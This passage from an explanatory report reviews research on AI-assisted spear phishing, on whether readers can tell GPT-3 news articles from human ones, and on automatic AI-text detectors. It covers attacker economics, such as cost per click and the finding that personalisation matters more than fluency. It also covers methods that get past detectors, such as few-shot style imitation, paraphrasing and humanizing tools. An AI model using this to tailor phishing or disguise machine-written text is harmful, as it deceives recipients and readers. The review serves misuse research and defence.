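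The figures for the first two trials come from Czybik and colleagues' review of earlier work. Rates from different trials are not comparable because the recipients and emails varied so much. Heiding and colleagues' participants, for example, had signed up for a study and expected marketing emails.

Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI now performed on par with human experts. But each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote a single email offering a research collaboration to their whole group, while the AI system researched each person and wrote to them individually. A fairer conclusion is that automated tailoring did about as well as one good human email aimed at a narrow audience. The team published the trial in a journal in 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’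 Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, but the AI-written emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

Czybik and colleagues found instead that emails personalised by people drew more than twice as many clicks as those personalised by AI. Attackers can probably do better with AI now than the study did, because it used freely available models on the researchers' own computers and made no special effort to optimise them. Generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model had written them. Fluent writing alone therefore gained the attacker nothing, and the improvement came from knowing something about the recipient, although the GPT-3 paper had described the writing as the bottleneck.

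### The price of a click

The savings are clearer than the gains in effectiveness. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes per person to research four targets and write to them by hand. Checking and correcting the AI's work took a person 2 minutes and 41 seconds, or about a minute when nothing needed correcting. The reviewed emails took about 92% less time than manual work, a saving close to that in the disinformation bot example, and review again made up nearly all the remaining labour. Full automation cost around four cents per email.

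Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalising an email at about three cents. This raised the click rate by 6.1 percentage points over generic phishing, so each additional click cost roughly 50 cents. Human personalisation raised it by 20.3 points. If that took 34 minutes per target, as in the other study, each additional click took nearly three hours of work. Combining two studies gives only a rough comparison, but the difference is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were well off. Writing the email by hand still makes sense for an attacker with one valuable target, but not for one with thousands.

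Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. This estimate is less reliable. They had no good data on how often a click leads to stolen money, so they used the rates at which legitimate marketing turns clicks into sales. They also counted 15 minutes of labour for every ordinary phishing email, even though real phishers send the same text to thousands of people. Ordinary phishing therefore never makes a profit in their model, which is hard to reconcile with how common it is. If ordinary phishing costs much less than they assumed, AI's advantage over it is smaller.

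Some newer studies measure how people judge the emails instead of how they act on them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written spear phishing as slightly less suspicious, on average, than harmless emails, though they readily recognized real phishing samples as more suspicious. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied the amount of workplace detail in AI-written messages and asked people whether they would open the link. Its premise is that cheap messages are not necessarily convincing, because a detail that doesn't fit the recipient's job can expose the attacker. But people rating emails in a survey are already paying attention to them, and may behave differently when handling a full inbox.

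Defenders can use cheap language models too. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. An office could not use a filter that blocked close to that share of its legitimate mail.

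## Could people tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones?

People mostly could not tell them apart. Sastry and Askell tested GPT-3's short news articles on American readers, who were right 52% of the time about whether a person or a machine had written an article, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The GPT-3 paper's misuse section relies on no other experiment.

### How the experiment worked

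GPT-3's training data contained a smaller share of news than GPT-2's, so the model often didn't write an article when given only an opening sentence. It tended to treat the sentence as a tweet and write replies. Brown and colleagues solved this with few-shot prompting, giving the model three earlier news articles followed by the title and subtitle of the article they wanted.

The researchers took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles, averaging about 215 words, from the news website newser.com. Eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each generated five articles per title. A program then chose the one closest in length to the human article, so nobody could pick the best-written one, and length was only a weak clue to whether a human wrote it.

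The researchers recruited about 80 people in the United States for each model and paid them $12 for roughly an hour. Half took one quiz, and half took another that covered the same 25 titles but swapped the human and machine articles. Participants rated each article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. They were not allowed to look anything up.

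Detection accuracy is the share of a participant's judgements that were correct, excluding "I don't know" answers. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers gave another group articles from a control model, a deliberately bad text generator with no sample articles to work from and more random output.

| Model | Parameters | Mean accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 160 million | 86% | 83–90% |
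| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

Earlier research had found that people get better at spotting machine-written text as they read more of it, so Brown and colleagues also ran a smaller test with longer articles. They used 12 world news stories from Reuters and gave the model one Reuters article as an example. GPT-3's versions averaged 498 words. To encourage close reading, the researchers added comprehension questions and revealed each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart. Participants' accuracy was 88% on the control model's articles and again 52% on GPT-3's, with a confidence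 interval of 48% to 57% for GPT-3.

### What 52% means

Both GPT-3 intervals include 50%, so the participants may have been guessing or may have been slightly able to tell the articles apart. The difference hardly matters in practice, because someone with 54% accuracy, the top of the interval for short articles, would get about one more article right out of 25 than someone tossing a coin.

The paper also reports extremely small p-values, but these come from comparing each model with the control model, which was deliberately made bad. They show that GPT-3's articles were harder to spot than the control model's. The paper does not report a test of whether people's accuracy differed from chance.

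The intervals reflect differences between participants but do not account for the choice of articles, which affected accuracy a great deal. The GPT-3 article that was hardest to recognise, about a split in the United Methodist Church over gay marriage, had an accuracy of 12%. Nearly nine in ten people who gave an opinion thought a person had written it, so they were not guessing at random. Its membership figures and references to The Washington Post may have made it look human. The easiest, with an accuracy of only 61%, was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's promise to wear the same tuxedo to every awards ceremony. GPT-3 described him on the red carpet with a paper bag over his head, and had a television host tell him three times in a row that he could change his mind. A different set of 25 titles could have produced a noticeably different average.

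Accuracy generally fell as the models got larger, but people did better on GPT-3 Large (68%) than on GPT-3 Medium (61%), which has half as many parameters. Each model had a different group of participants, and the researchers excluded 24 of the 81 people in the Large group but only 7 of the 80 in the Medium group, so differences between the groups may account for some of this gap. The overall decline from 76% to 52% is much too big to explain that way. Participants also did worse on the larger models' articles despite spending longer on them.

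Outside the experiment, GPT-3's articles might have been even harder to recognise. A propagandist would throw away the weak ones, while the program selected by length alone. The participants also knew that a machine had written some of the articles, which an ordinary reader in 2020 had little reason to suspect. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviews a small study that suggests how much a warning can matter. Its 21 participants chatted with a partner who was either a person or an AI. Their accuracy was 85% when they knew in advance that the partner might be an AI, and 52% when they did not.

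The ban on looking things up, by contrast, made GPT-3's articles harder to detect. GPT-3 had no access to the facts behind the headlines, and Brown and colleagues say that factual errors can reveal that an article was machine-written. A reader who searched for the Methodist story could have compared it with other reports.

### Was it "a concerning milestone"?

Brown and colleagues worried that a model could replace the human writers behind many kinds of misuse. If readers can't tell GPT-3's articles from a journalist's, then GPT-3 writes well enough to replace those writers for at least one kind of text. In that case, a website also could not rely on its readers to notice and report machine-written articles of this length.

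The experiment is much weaker evidence about harm, because it measured only recognition. The researchers did not ask participants whether they believed the articles or would share them. Readers can doubt an article they think a journalist wrote, or believe one they know a machine wrote. Goldstein and colleagues later tested whether GPT-3's propaganda persuaded readers. Judging whether news is true is a separate task that people also find hard. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South Africans rated true news about their country more accurately than foreigners did, with an average error of 40% against 52%, but they did worse on AI-written fake news, with an error of 62% against 55%.

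The table also shows a more gradual change than the word "milestone" suggests. Accuracy was already down to 60% for a smaller model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a spammer could have managed with text that four readers in ten failed to recognise as machine-written.

### The clues that mislead people

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, also found that readers were close to chance at telling GPT-3's writing from people's. They asked 780 people to judge whether each of five texts was written by a human or a machine. The texts were stories, local news articles or recipes, and came from people, GPT-2 or GPT-3. Accuracy was 57.9% for those distinguishing human writing from GPT-2's and 49.9% for those distinguishing it from GPT-3's. For GPT-3's news articles alone it was 51%. The set-up differed too much from Brown and colleagues' to compare the figures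 directly.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 people. Written advice about what to look for raised accuracy to 52%, and practice on pairs of human and machine texts raised it to 53%. Practice on single texts with explained answers was the only method with a statistically significant effect overall. It raised accuracy to 55%, though people trained this way were only 53% accurate on news.

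The participants' explanations help show why they did so badly. They mentioned spelling, grammar and style about twice as often as content, although GPT-3 rarely made such mistakes. They also disagreed about whether errors pointed to a human or a machine. About two-thirds of all guesses in the GPT-3 groups were "human", so people underestimated GPT-3.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied such clues in more detail. They showed 4,600 people self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and holiday rental listings. Accuracy in the three main experiments was between 50% and 52%. It changed little when people were paid for correct answers or told after each answer whether they were right.

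The participants agreed with one another more often than chance would produce, which means they shared wrong ideas. They took grammatical errors as a sign of AI, though such errors were more common in human writing. They also thought first-person pronouns and talk of family pointed to a human author, but these were no guide. Some clues did work, and a simple rule that flagged any text other readers had marked as nonsensical or repetitive would have been right 58.8% of the time.

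People's mistakes were predictable enough that Jakesch and colleagues could use the participants' judgements to select AI-written profiles that looked especially human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Someone running fake accounts could use the same method without a better language model.

### Have readers improved?

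Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 of whether people can recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. Only 2 of the 24 estimates of accuracy for text were clearly above 50%. In one of the studies, 21 security professionals were right about phishing-related material 57% of the time.

The count of two slightly understates how well people recognise AI-written text. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each had read, so a study with few judges could hardly ever show a result clearly above chance. Two assessors of applications to a physical therapy course recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet this does not count as clearly above 50%.

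The most recent large study of news, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), is not very reliable. It reports that 1,054 people could not distinguish human news fragments from those of six models, the newest being GPT-4o, from 2024. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which left very few human ones for comparison. The study also reports only 2,318 judgements, although there should be more than 5,000 if every participant rated at least five fragments, as it states.

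Some people are very good at telling AI articles from human ones, however. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired nine freelancers to judge magazine and newspaper articles alongside AI versions with the same titles. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones, and were confident in their answers. The five who often used AI for writing or editing caught 93% and wrongly flagged 4%. Those five went on to judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. They still succeeded when the researchers had a model paraphrase its articles or told it which giveaways to avoid.

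The five readers looked for words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic sentences, vague optimistic endings and quotations that sounded alike. Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, and Russell and colleagues chose four of them because they resembled the first one who did well. Individuals were also less reliable than the group. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model, and none of those the model had written to avoid detection.

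The readers of 2020 had almost no chance to learn such habits because GPT-3 was not yet public, so their 52% accuracy may partly reflect inexperience. It is hard to know whether practice would have helped as much with GPT-3, which may not have had such a recognisable style.

### Automatic detectors

Brown and colleagues suggested that software might do better than people, and on unaltered text it now does. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose language model given a simple request, also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but other tests have found similarly low error rates. *AI-written admissions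 essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false alarms from Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors raised more false alarms when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI.

Small differences in the false alarm rate matter because most of the writing checked may be human. Suppose a news site checks 10,000 articles, of which 100 are machine-written, with a detector that catches 97 of them. If the detector also flags 4% of the human articles, or 396, about four in five of its flags will be wrong. At 0.5%, about a third will be wrong. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) recommend that an organisation decide which error rate it can tolerate before choosing a detector. According to Chicago Booth, their business school, they tested four detectors on about 2,000 human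 passages, including news articles, and on AI versions of them. Only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy.

Detectors do less well when someone tries to evade them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. The detectors caught almost every passage that a model had written from a short, plain request. When the model first saw five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of its passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing. This method, few-shot prompting, also produced GPT-3's news articles.

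Paraphrasing affects some detectors much more than others. In Russell and colleagues' test, the free detector Binoculars caught 100% of GPT-4o articles before paraphrasing and 60% afterwards, while Pangram and GPTZero still caught them all. *ARB* (2026) describes an experiment in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered detectors' accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points. Tools that rewrite text to make it seem human can reduce detection further. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero recognised fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten research abstracts that had been run through such tools. Pangram also flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts that AI had only lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%.

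Light editing is a problem for using detectors against fake news, because real newspapers use AI too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written. Even if the two detectors had agreed on every article, they could have shown only how the text was produced, and a newspaper's AI-written report may be true.
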